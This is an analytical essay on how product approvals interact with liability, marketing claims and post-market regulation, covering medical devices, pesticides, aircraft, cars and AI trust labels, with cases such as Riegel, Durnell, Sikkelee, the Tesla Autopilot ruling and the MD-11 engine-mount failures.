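Charles Riegel's catheter had been through full premarket approval. During heart surgery in 1996, a doctor inflated the Medtronic balloon in Riegel's coronary artery to ten atmospheres, and it burst. The label set a limit of eight and warned against using the device in arteries as diseased as his. Riegel and his wife sued over the design, the label and the manufacture. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court barred the claims, eight to one. The FDA had examined this device for safety, and Medtronic then needed the agency's permission for any change affecting safety. The approved design was therefore a federal requirement, and a verdict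 requiring a different design would have added to that requirement.

Makers thus had more protection from suits when the review was deeper. This is sensible, because a finding that a device resembles an older one gives a court little reason to stop asking whether it is safe. It also leaves most makers open to suits, since about 98 percent of reviewed devices reach the market by clearance, according to Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*.

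The difference between the two routes can be worth billions of dollars. DePuy's metal-on-metal hip had only been cleared, so patients could sue over its design, and in 2013 the company agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle some 8,000 claims. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a wire for implanted defibrillators, had premarket approval. Medtronic stopped selling it in 2007 because some had fractured. A fractured wire could shock patients needlessly or fail to deliver a shock they needed. Federal courts relied on *Riegel* to dismiss most of the patients' claims, and Medtronic settled in 2010 for $268 million.

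The Sprint Fidelis case also exposes a weakness in the principle. The FDA had approved the wire as a supplement to an earlier approval, without a clinical trial of the new design. Medtronic got the protection that comes with the most rigorous approval route, though the agency had studied this wire far less closely than *Riegel* suggests.

Patients can still sue the maker of an approved device for breaking the FDA's rules, for example by building it differently from the approved design. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting in *Riegel*, objected that this does nothing for people injured by an approved device that was built correctly but was still unsafe. More than 500 suits over the Dalkon Shield were pending when Congress passed the 1976 law, and Ginsburg found no sign that Congress meant to stop such suits. Justice Stevens agreed with her about the history and doubted that Congress foresaw the law's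 effect on these suits. He voted with the majority because "requirement" is a broad word, which the Court had already read in other statutes to include the duties behind injury suits.

When a suit over a cleared device goes ahead, the judge has to decide whether the jury should hear about the clearance. A federal judge handling suits over pelvic mesh implants excluded evidence of clearance, and an appeals court agreed in 2016, partly because clearance had little to do with safety and could mislead the jurors. Other judges have let juries hear the evidence along with an explanation of what clearance means. Letting juries hear it seems better when there is time for the explanation, because jurors who hear nothing about the FDA may assume that it approved the device or never reviewed it.

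### The Roundup ruling of 2026

In June 2026 the Supreme Court applied *Riegel* to pesticide labels. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first approved the weedkiller Roundup in 1974, without a cancer warning, and has since concluded several times that its active ingredient, glyphosate, is not likely to cause cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer research agency classifies glyphosate as a probable carcinogen. John Durnell used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label had not warned him.

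In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that result by seven votes to two. Federal pesticide law bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. A manufacturer must use the label the EPA approved until the agency accepts another, so the majority reasoned that Missouri could not make Monsanto pay for using the approved label.

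Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, answered that the statute makes approval only "prima facie evidence" of compliance, meaning rebuttable evidence. In her example, the EPA approved a Roundup label in 1999 that did not mention leaks, then found that the product could leak or spray onto the user, and penalised Monsanto for selling it with an inadequate label. This suggests that the EPA has brought at least one case against a maker for using an approved label, although the government had assured the Court that it does not.

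The ruling does not protect every product that a federal agency has called safe. In *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), law professor Michael Herz stresses that it was based on one provision of one statute and that people can still sue Monsanto on grounds other than a failure to warn. That limit holds for cars, whose makers are subject to a saving clause. But the majority listed several other federal statutes with similar labelling clauses, and companies covered by those will certainly cite the case.

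### Suing the FAA and suing the maker

In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that people injured by a certified aircraft could not sue the agency that certified it. The case arose from two fires. In July 1973, a fire started in a rear lavatory of a Boeing 707 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris for the Brazilian airline Varig. The pilots landed the plane, but 124 of the 135 people on board died. The airline and the families blamed a towel bin that could not contain a fire, although regulations required it to. The other fire brought down a small air taxi near Las Vegas in 1968, killing four people, after the fuel line to its cabin heater was installed incorrectly. The taxi's owner, John Dowdle, had bought the aircraft partly because he took the FAA's certificate for the heater as a sign that the aircraft was airworthy.

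Nothing indicated that any inspector had looked at the bin or the heater. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the FAA made only a "spot check" of work for which the manufacturer and operator stayed responsible. The agency had fewer than 400 engineers, while the maker of a single wide-body airliner might submit about 300,000 drawings and changes. Congress had kept the government immune from suits over policy choices, and the Court treated the decision about how much to check as a policy choice. Dowdle's reliance on the certificate gave him no claim against the agency that issued it.

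Injured people therefore have to seek compensation from the manufacturer, and *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* tested whether a manufacturer could use the certificate as a defence. David Sikkelee died in 2005 when the Cessna he was flying crashed. His widow, Jill Sikkelee, blamed the carburettor on its Lycoming engine. Bolts and washers held the carburettor's two halves together, and she said the design should have used safety wire instead. A Lycoming employee who also acted for the FAA had ordered the use of bolts in 1965, and the FAA certified the engine with them the next year. In 1971 and 1972 the agency warned Lycoming that such bolts were working loose. The company responded by advising mechanics to check the bolts and tighten them if necessary.

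A federal appeals court in Philadelphia let the design claims proceed in 2016 because Congress had told the FAA to set "minimum standards" and had preserved other legal remedies. Congress had also limited suits over older small aircraft in 1994, which would have been largely unnecessary if certification already blocked them. Lycoming then argued that it could not have switched to safety wire without the FAA's permission. The court rejected that argument in 2018 because the FAA had allowed similar changes before and there was no clear evidence that it would have refused this one. A dissenting judge thought a company cannot be liable for failing to do something it needs permission to do. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2020.

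The federal government sided with Lycoming on the law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in December 2019, argued that a jury should not be able to reject a design feature the FAA has approved, because aircraft cross state lines and makers cannot satisfy fifty sets of design rules. The government would still have allowed suits against makers that concealed information during certification, departed from the approved design or failed to report problems afterwards.

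This position is hard to reconcile with the government's argument in *Varig*, which described certification as a spot check and placed the responsibility on the manufacturer. In *Sikkelee* the government treated the same process as a federal judgement that a design is safe. If courts accepted both arguments, Jill Sikkelee could not have sued either the FAA or Lycoming over the choice of bolts.

In 2021 Boeing accepted liability to the families of those killed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and it did not try to defend the 737 MAX in court by citing its type certificate. In November 2025, in the first civil trial over the crash, a Chicago jury awarded more than $28 million to the family of one passenger.

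### The breast implants and the notified body

In Europe a private company often issues the certificate, so it may be possible to sue the certifier. PIP, a French company that made breast implants filled with industrial silicone, collapsed in 2010 and could not compensate the women who had them. Thousands of them sued TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had certified PIP's quality system.

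One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, received her implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012 on medical advice. She asked for €40,000. Her lawyers argued that an auditor who looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have noticed that the company was not using the approved silicone.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on her case in February 2017. Under the directive then in force, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the maker's business records. But once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that the directive was meant to protect patients, but left the question of whether a negligent notified body owed them damages to national law.

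Women with the same implants, made under the same certificate, could get different results depending on the country where they sued. Germany's federal court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because nothing had alerted TÜV Rheinland to the fraud. In 2020 the same court accepted that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients. French appeal courts found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

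The 2017 ruling also gave notified bodies an incentive not to open the invoices, because they would then be less likely to find evidence that obliged them to investigate. The EU has since made unannounced audits compulsory, which partly corrects this.

European law on makers is closer to the American general rule. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a court must presume that a product is defective if the injured person shows that it breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of damage. A maker that complied gets no presumption that its product was free of defects, and it has a defence only if complying with the law caused the defect.

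### Whether compliance should be a full defence

Some lawyers and companies would go further than *Riegel* and make compliance a complete defence, and some proposals would give similar protection to AI developers that pass an audit. Part of the argument is that an engineer can read a regulation before designing a product, but cannot predict what a jury in another state will think of the design ten years later. If the jury disagrees with the regulator, the maker may have to satisfy both.

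Supporters also argue that regulators judge risk better than juries do. The majority in *Riegel* pointed out that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped. The FDA once allowed the sale of a pump for children with failing hearts, although fewer than half of the children who used it survived. That decision was reasonable because the children had few alternatives, but a jury considering one child's death might find it hard to see that.

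There is some evidence that liability can hold back innovation. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied US medical implants after lawsuits over a failed jaw implant reached the suppliers of its raw materials. Large suppliers stopped selling to implant makers, and patenting of new implants fell sharply compared with other medical devices. But those suppliers sold general-purpose plastics and had no part in designing the implants. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of materials but left implant makers liable for their own designs.

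Critics of a full defence reply that rules go out of date. A full defence would have protected aircraft makers that were still following the FAA's 1970 safety criteria in 2024. The majority in *Durnell* answered a similar objection by listing the EPA's powers to demand new data, change a label or cancel an approval, and its duty to review each pesticide every 15 years. Those powers are a weak substitute for a lawsuit if the agency lacks the staff or the will to use them, and 15 years is a long time for people to use a product with an inadequate warning.

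Regulators also miss things that manufacturers know, as the FAA did with MCAS, and lawsuits sometimes uncover them. In 2010 a young woman in Georgia died in a Chevrolet Cobalt whose ignition had slipped out of the "run" position. An engineer working for her parents' lawyer took apart ignition switches and found that General Motors had changed the part without changing its number. US regulators had twice considered investigating the cars' airbag failures and decided not to. General Motors began recalling the cars in 2014 and eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. If compliance had blocked the parents' suit at the start, their lawyer would have had no reason to hire the engineer.

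An obvious compromise is to allow the defence but deny it to companies that mislead the regulator. Michigan tried this for drugs in 1995, barring most suits over medicines the FDA had approved unless the maker had withheld or misrepresented information. The exception proved hard to use. In 2001 the Supreme Court held in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* that patients cannot sue a company for deceiving the FDA, because policing such fraud is the agency's job. A federal appeals court then ruled that Michigan patients could use the exception only if the FDA itself had found fraud. Another appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court split evenly on the question in 2008. Michigan repealed the law in 2023.

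Texas gives compliance less weight. Since 2003, it has presumed that a company is not liable if it met a mandatory federal standard covering the risk in question. The injured person can overcome that presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the company withheld or misrepresented relevant information when the regulator was setting it. These exceptions address the two main objections to a full defence, but the person who must prove them has the least access to the evidence. It would be fairer to make the company show what it told the regulator, since it has the records.

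## Rules on how makers describe an approval

Few buyers read a product's approval documents. Most learn about the approval from packaging, a website or an advertisement, where a company can make a narrow finding sound like a broad promise without stating anything false. Regulators have responded mainly by restricting the words a maker may use, and researchers have tested some of that wording on readers.

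### "Cleared" and "approved"

The most direct of these rules covers US medical devices that the FDA cleared because they were substantially equivalent to an older device. Under section 807.97 of the Code of Federal Regulations, clearance "does not in any way denote official approval of the device". A maker that uses its clearance to create an impression of official approval has misbranded the device, which makes it illegal to sell. Under the broader law that FDA's *Labeling Requirements* summarises, labelling misbrands a device if it is misleading "in any particular", whether through a statement or an omission.

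Companies that make or distribute medical devices for the US market generally have to register with the FDA every year and list their products. The FDA gives each company a registration number without evaluating its products. Under Section 807.39, a company that implies the number is a sign of approval misbrands its devices.

Only those of these devices that have been through full premarket approval are "FDA approved". Until Congress repealed the ban in 1997, federal law prohibited even their makers from mentioning FDA approval in labelling or advertising. The ban kept out true and useful information, but it also stopped companies from using the agency's name as a selling point. The present rule depends on buyers knowing that "cleared" means less than "approved", but both words probably sound like an endorsement to anyone outside the industry.

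The FDA seldom cites either section. The law firm Goodwin searched the agency's warning letters from 2017 to late 2022 and found four that cited section 807.97 and thirteen that cited section 807.39. Many of the clearance rule violations were simple, such as a website that called a cleared device "FDA approved" or listed clearances under the heading "FDA Approvals". The agency was clearing thousands of devices a year, so four letters could mean that nearly all makers obey the rule or that the FDA rarely checks their websites.

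### Registration certificates

Twelve of the thirteen letters about registration concerned masks and antibody tests sold during the COVID-19 pandemic. In nearly every case, the seller's website displayed a "certificate of FDA registration" that another company had produced, although the FDA does not issue such certificates.

FDA's *Shenzhen Weifa Technology Co., Ltd* (2021), a warning letter to a Chinese mask seller, describes a typical example. The company called its masks "FDA certificated" and displayed a certificate with the FDA's logo beside a respirator. A disclaimer on the certificate said that the certificate did not denote FDA approval and quoted section 807.39. The FDA found that buyers could easily overlook the disclaimer because of its small print and position, and that it did not reduce the misleading impression.

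The FDA reached the same conclusion two months later in *Irvin, Inc* (2021), a letter to a South Carolina company whose certificates bore the logo and a picture of an eagle. In a third letter that June, the FDA (2021) called the disclaimers "legible" but still found that they did not help. A company therefore cannot rely on a true statement in small print to correct a false impression that the rest of the page creates.

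The FDA based these findings on its own reading of the certificates and did not test the certificates on buyers. The Shenzhen and South Carolina companies were also selling masks that the agency had never cleared, so it could have acted against them without deciding whether the disclaimers worked. The letters give little guidance on the harder case of a properly cleared device with a prominent disclaimer.

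The FDA also wrote to 25 companies that issued the certificates, 16 in China and the rest in the United States, and asked them to stop (Shaw-Dore, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021, *China Office Sees Increase in Use of Misleading Medical Device Registration "Certificates"*). Manufacturers were passing the certificates to importers, and some companies may not have known what registration meant. Registration records are already public, so the FDA saw no purpose for a certificate except to imply approval. Stopping the certificates is a better remedy than judging the size of their disclaimers, though the companies could ignore the request.

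Buyers can check a device's real status in the public databases, and the FDA has a page explaining how. This helps a hospital's purchasing department more than someone buying masks in a hurry, who would look up the device only if they already doubted the certificate.

### Advertising crash-test stars

The US government's star ratings for cars raise a different problem, because a carmaker that advertises five stars is usually telling the truth. NHTSA puts new models through one frontal and two side crash tests, which go beyond what federal law requires, and assesses how easily they roll over. It combines the results into an overall rating of up to five stars.

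NHTSA's *Government 5-Star Safety Ratings for Motor Vehicles Advertising and Communication Usage Guidelines* allows a company to write that a car received the "highest" rating but advises against calling the car "safest", "perfect" or "flawless". "Safest" is a claim about the car itself rather than its rating, and many cars can share the highest rating. Advertisers may not add up stars from different tests, use decimals or claim more than five stars. If NHTSA has identified a safety concern, the advertisement should display it directly beneath the stars. The government's logo should appear right next to the rating, so that readers do not think the agency endorses the whole advertisement.

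The guidelines allow advertisers to compare frontal and overall ratings only between cars of the same body style whose weights are within 250 pounds of each other. In the frontal test a car hits a fixed barrier, which is roughly like hitting another car of the same weight. When a light car collides with a heavy one, the people in the light car are usually hurt more badly, even if both cars have five stars. Advertisers may compare side and rollover ratings regardless of weight.

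Tesla has clashed with NHTSA twice over the agency's star ratings. In 2013 it announced that its Model S had earned the equivalent of 5.4 stars, and the agency replied that it does not rate cars above five. The November 2013 version of NHTSA's guidelines calls a claim of 5.6 stars "inaccurate and misleading to consumers".

In October 2018 Tesla wrote that its Model 3 had the lowest probability of injury of any car NHTSA had ever tested. NHTSA responded that there is no "safest" vehicle among those with five stars. Its chief counsel also sent Tesla a cease-and-desist letter and asked the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, to investigate (Los Angeles Times, 2019). Tesla refused to withdraw the claim. According to CBS News' *Feds Demanded Tesla To Stop Claiming Model 3 Safest Vehicle Ever Tested* (2019), the company argued that 40 percent of cars now had five stars,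 so buyers needed help telling them apart. The claim was still on Tesla's website in August 2019.

Tesla was right that a top rating shared by 40 percent of cars does little to help buyers choose, and it based its claim on NHTSA's own measurements. But a ranking of every car ever tested has to compare heavy cars with light ones, which the frontal test cannot do. It also treats small differences as meaningful, although each model normally goes through each type of crash only once. NHTSA could have answered Tesla's argument by making the tests harder or publishing finer ratings with a margin of error. Instead, it insisted that five-star cars cannot be ranked, which left buyers with no official way to distinguish among them.

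The agency relies mostly on publicity to sanction makers. It may put a "Buyer Alert" beside the car's rating or issue a press release. In an egregious case it may remove the rating and forbid the maker to use it, and it may refer knowing misstatements to the Justice Department. Removing the rating may be the strongest sanction against a company that wants to advertise its score, but it also deprives buyers of the test result.

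### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

A product's name can lead people to assume a level of safety that no test supports. In 2019 IIHS surveyed about 2,000 drivers about five driver-assistance systems, telling them only the names. Of those asked about Tesla's "Autopilot", 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it, although Tesla instructed drivers to keep them on. No more than 33 percent thought the same of any other system, including General Motors' Super Cruise, which did allow hands-free driving on some motorways.

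The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, brought a case against Tesla for using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for cars that could not drive themselves. It also objected to a line on Tesla's website describing a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced in December that the department had adopted an administrative judge's finding that both names were misleading. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The department permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to stop misusing "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would take effect.

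Tesla had already renamed the more advanced system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed in February that Tesla had since stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided the suspension. Tesla changed the wording when it risked losing sales in California, but had not done so after NHTSA's letter in 2018. The advertisements at issue dated from May 2021, so the remedy took nearly five years.

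Tesla also sued in February 2026 to overturn the decision. In a filing quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026), it argued that nobody could buy or use either system without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that the car was not autonomous. According to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* (2026), Tesla complained that the department had never proved customers were confused. Electrek, a trade site that is scathing about the lawsuit, reports that a poll by Tesla's own expert found that the names at least partly confused about a third of buyers.

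If that figure is accurate, it damages Tesla's argument. A warning that two-thirds of buyers understand may be adequate for a radio, but a driver who misunderstands this system may stop watching the road. Tesla's repeated statements were probably easier to notice than the small print on the mask certificates, so the case is a stronger test of whether a company can correct a misleading product name with disclaimers.

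Buyers who sued Tesla have had less success than the regulator. In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that they could not sue as a class, because they had not proved that every member saw the same allegedly false statement about the cars' hardware, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider, Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports. A regulator can act on an advertisement that is likely to mislead people, and does not need to trace who read it. Without a class action, few buyers would find it worthwhile to sue over the price of a software option.

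Britain has chosen to regulate the terms used to market self-driving cars before the cars are common. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government reserve particular words and symbols for vehicles it has authorised as self-driving, and a business that uses them to promote any other vehicle commits an offence. It is also an offence to market an unauthorised vehicle in a way that is likely to confuse people about whether it can safely and legally drive itself. Either offence can lead to a fine or up to two years in prison. In June 2025 the government consulted on reserving terms such as "self-driving" and "driverless", and it planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

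A list of reserved words gives companies clear notice, which California's case-by-case approach did not. The second offence is necessary because companies can always invent names that are not on the list. The British approach also makes "self-driving" an official term, so the term's value to buyers will depend on how demanding the authorisation is. The Act's safety principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, who still have accidents.

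### What the CE mark means

The CE mark appears on products sold in the European Union, and under a 2008 EU regulation only the manufacturer or its authorised representative may affix it. By affixing the mark, the manufacturer takes responsibility for the product's conformity with all the EU requirements that provide for it. The European Commission advises buyers that the mark does not mean the EU or any other authority has approved the product as safe.

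On a medical device, a four-digit number beside the CE mark identifies the notified body involved in the assessment. A simple device whose maker declared compliance without a notified body carries the mark with no number. A hospital buyer who knows this can look up the notified body, but a patient is unlikely to notice the difference. ANEC, which represents European consumers in standards work, has proposed moving the mark from consumer products to the technical file, where the inspectors it is meant for can find it. This would remove a source of confusion while losing little information that shoppers can use.

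Article 7 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation also prohibits names, pictures or text that may mislead people about a device's purpose, safety or performance. A maker may not credit the device with properties it lacks, give a false impression of what it can treat or diagnose, fail to mention a likely risk of using it as intended, or suggest uses the assessment did not cover. For example, a company whose software was assessed for reading chest X-rays could not hint in a brochure that the software also reads brain scans.

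This last restriction addresses a weakness of US section 807.97, which controls how a maker describes the FDA's decision but does not itself require the maker to explain what the decision covered. Other US rules restrict the promotion of unapproved uses. EU consumer law also bans false claims that a public or private body has approved a product. None of these rules prevents a buyer from misreading a correctly used CE mark.

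### Experiments on drug approvals

The best evidence on how the public reads an approval concerns drugs, not devices or cars. *Communicating Uncertainties About Prescription Drugs to the Public* (2011), by the physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, reports an online survey of a national sample of 2,944 American adults. Of those surveyed, 39 percent believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25 percent believed that it approves only drugs without serious side effects. Both beliefs are false, because the FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, as it does for devices, and a modest benefit can be enough.

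Schwartz and Woloshin then tested whether a short explanation would help. Participants chose between two cholesterol drugs, one shown to reduce heart attacks and the other shown only to lower cholesterol, and between two heartburn drugs, one newly approved and the other approved eight years earlier. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive no explanation, an explanation alone, or an explanation with advice. For the cholesterol drugs, the explanation was that a drug that improves a test result does not always improve patients' health. For the heartburn drugs, it was that a new drug's safety takes time to establish. The advice was to ask for the drug with better evidence or a longer record.

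| What people read | Chose the drug shown to reduce heart attacks | Chose the older heartburn drug |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 59% | 34% |
| Explanation | 71% | 53% |
| Explanation and advice | 71% | 53% |

The explanations increased the better-supported choices by 12 and 19 percentage points, and the advice added nothing. Once people knew what the evidence lacked, they apparently did not need to be told which drug to prefer. But 29 percent still chose the cholesterol drug with weaker evidence, and 47 percent chose the newer heartburn drug. The choices were hypothetical, and people read the explanation just before making them. A patient who reads the same explanation in a leaflet weeks before visiting a doctor may not remember it.

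A single favourable word can lead people to read too much into an approval. The FDA uses "breakthrough" for some drugs when early evidence suggests a substantial improvement over existing treatments. Tamar Krishnamurti, with Woloshin, Schwartz and Baruch Fischhoff, tested the term in *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language* (2015). They gave 597 people one of five short descriptions of a newly approved cancer drug. One contained only the facts, two added either "breakthrough" or "promising", and two added "breakthrough" and explained that the drug's continued approval either "may be" or "is" contingent on further trials.

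About a quarter of the people who read "breakthrough" rated the drug very or completely effective, compared with about a tenth of those who read only the facts. "Promising" had a similar effect. The facts were the same in each description, so the label must have raised people's expectations. The firmer explanation, with "is", reduced this overconfidence more than the one with "may be". Readers can easily take "may be" as a formality, though a cautious drafter might prefer it because it commits the agency to less.

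Doctors also misread approvals. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues surveyed nearly 700 American physicians for *Physicians' Knowledge About FDA Approval Standards* (2016). About 70 percent wrongly believed that every approved drug must have a clinically important effect as well as a statistically significant one. More than half thought the "breakthrough" label required strong evidence, such as randomised trials. A regulator therefore cannot assume that professional buyers will interpret an approval correctly and explain it to everyone else.

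Standard disclaimers have worked less well than the explanations. Sellers of dietary supplements in the United States must state beside certain health claims that the FDA has not evaluated them. In 2015, Kesselheim, Connolly and colleagues reviewed research on these notices and concluded that they do not reliably convey their intended message. Schwartz and Woloshin's explanations told readers what was still unknown about the drugs and why it mattered to their choice, whereas a supplement notice tells them that the FDA has not evaluated a claim. These studies did not compare the two kinds of wording directly, so the difference in results may also reflect the attention people pay in an experiment. Still, a device maker that wants patients to understand a clearance would do better to write "no clinical trial has tested this implant in patients", where that is true, than "clearance does not denote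 official approval".

### Trust labels for AI

Experiments with trust labels for AI have mostly measured whether people trust a labelled system more, not whether they understand the label. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others. They asked about AI in low-stakes and high-stakes situations, with and without a label showing that an auditor had checked the system. The label increased trust and willingness to use the AI, especially where the stakes were high. Participants thought a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection but was less able to settle doubts about how well the AI performed.

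That result is worrying if the audit did not cover the danger the user has in mind, though companies that sell audited AI systems may welcome it. A person might trust a medical AI more because an auditor had checked how it stores data, even though the auditor had not checked how often it misses a tumour. Trust also increased most where misplaced trust would do the most harm.

Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues found a weaker effect in *In Seal We Trust?* (2024). In their experiment, seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, although trust rose among participants who trusted the organisation behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that somebody had verified the system, but they understood these seals least.

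The two results are compatible if people judge a label mainly by who issued it, since few can evaluate the audit. A respected issuer could then raise trust in good and bad systems equally. To find out whether a label informs people, researchers would have to show the same label on systems with different test results and see whether users relied less on the worse ones. They could also compare a plain seal with one that names the hazards tested and the failures found. Until a label has passed such a test, higher trust among the people who read it is poor evidence that it works.

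## Powers to act against a compliant product

Regulators of aircraft, cars and medical devices can act against a product after it goes on sale, even if it meets every applicable standard. Depending on the product, they can order a repair, halt sales or ban its use. These powers help regulators deal with some dangers that no test before sale would have revealed, but they depend on somebody reporting the first failures and on the regulator recognising what the reports mean.

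### How the FAA orders a fix

The FAA's main tool is the airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to everyone who operates a given type of aircraft, engine or part. Under eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives*, the agency issues one when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. It does not have to find a breach of any design standard, so an aircraft that fully matches its type certificate can still be illegal to fly.

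The first report often comes from the manufacturer, which must tell the FAA about certain failures and defects. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) sets a 24-hour deadline, which starts only when the company determines that a reportable failure has occurred. The company need not report a failure it blames on improper maintenance. According to FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, an FAA engineer then prepares a worksheet, which begins the decision on whether to issue a directive. A draft of FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Manual* notes that some technical information is available only from outside the agency, so the engineer may have to ask the manufacturer for more facts.

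The FAA normally publishes a proposed directive, invites comments and then issues the final version. If delay would endanger people, it can put the directive into force at once and take comments afterwards. A directive may require inspections, limits on how crews fly the aircraft, or a modification. The manufacturer must submit a design change if the FAA finds one necessary. An operator that has not complied commits a new violation with every flight. An operator may propose a different fix, but only one that gives an acceptable level of safety. When no fix is available, the FAA can ground the aircraft. The National Research Council described directives as, in effect, required changes to designs that the FAA had already certified.

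The FAA used the urgent procedure in November 2025. On 4 November, the left engine of a UPS MD-11 cargo jet and the pylon attaching it broke off the wing during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three crew members and 12 people on the ground. Four days later, the FAA banned all MD-11s from flying until their operators had inspected and corrected them by a method it approved. On 14 November, it extended the ban to the DC-10 and MD-10, which have similar pylons. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) counted 167 affected US aircraft. The order stated that the cause was still under investigation and did not say that the aircraft had failed any standard.

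Regulators can also issue a directive before anyone has died. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 suddenly lost altitude. Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation may corrupt data that the flight controls need, and according to EASA, the European aviation regulator, a software update had introduced the weakness. EASA issued an emergency directive on 28 November. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that about 6,000 aircraft worldwide were potentially affected and that the FAA's matching order covered about 545. Most of the affected aircraft needed only an earlier version of the software, so airlines had modified all but about 100 by the following Monday.

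### Ten broken bearings

There had been more warning about the MD-11 than about the A320. Each engine mount contains a bearing with a steel outer ring, called the race, between two lugs that help hold the pylon to the wing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, reported in its *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* that on the aircraft that crashed, fatigue cracks had spread around the race and split it in two. The NTSB found that the same part had already failed 10 times on other MD-11s. Companies had reported only four of those failures to the FAA. Board member Tom Chapman said they should have reported all 10, according to AJC's *Years before UPS plane crash, similar flaws were recorded* (2026).

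The four reports did not alarm the FAA. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing-maintained plane flaw found 10 other times, NTSB finds*, FAA manager Brian Knaup testified that Boeing aircraft have more than 20,000 reported service problems a year. About 100 involve smoke in the cockpit, which is enough for the FAA to look for a trend, but four broken bearings in 14 years are not. Counting reports is a reasonable way to sort 20,000 of them, but it finds common faults. Somebody has to work out what a broken part could do in order to notice a rare fault that can tear off an engine.

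In 2011 Boeing wrongly told MD-11 operators that a broken bearing would not endanger a flight. It had been responsible for the aircraft since merging with its maker, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997. Engineers believed that if one lug failed, the other would carry the load and mechanics would easily see the damage. A former Boeing safety engineer points out in AVweb's *A Systems Safety Look at UPS Flight 2976* that the lugs had counted as secondary structure since the MD-11's certification in 1990. Secondary structure gets fewer inspections because its failure is not supposed to be catastrophic. The mistaken judgement at certification therefore also led people to discount the later evidence against it.

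In 2015 Boeing asked the FAA to let airlines go 29,260 flights between detailed inspections instead of 19,900. Boeing had by then received seven reports of bearing failures, but its request relied on older data. The FAA approved the request after a month without asking for more data, according to WTOP News' *NTSB* (2026). The UPS aircraft had made 21,043 flights when it crashed, so the old schedule would have required a detailed inspection before then.

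That inspection might not have saved the aircraft. ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026) reports that the aircraft's maintenance contractor said UPS had asked it to check for corrosion, not bearing failure. UPS answered that it had relied on Boeing's assurances. The failures documented between 2002 and 2009 also happened after 6,058 to 13,650 flights, so even the old interval was too long to catch them. In May 2026 the FAA let MD-11s return to service on condition that operators replace the bearings every 4,000 flights.

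### Recalls of cars that meet every standard

Federal law gives carmakers two separate reasons to recall a vehicle: noncompliance with a safety standard and a safety-related defect. A defect can be in the vehicle's performance, construction, components or materials, whether or not any standard covers them. In a 1975 case about truck wheels that broke, often under overloaded campers, a federal appeals court held that a defect means a significant number of failures in normal use, including failures caused by misuse that the maker could have foreseen.

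A maker that decides its cars have a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days, notify the owners and provide a free remedy. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall, but makers usually start one before NHTSA orders it. In December 2025, for example, Waymo recalled about 3,000 driverless taxis because their software sometimes drove past stopped school buses. No federal standard tests how a car's software responds to a school bus.

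The Takata airbag recall shows how slowly these powers can work. The inflators used ammonium nitrate, which gradually breaks down in heat and moisture. After some years it could burn so fast that it burst its metal container and fired fragments at the person in the seat. Federal crash tests use new cars, so an airbag that would become dangerous in ten years could pass.

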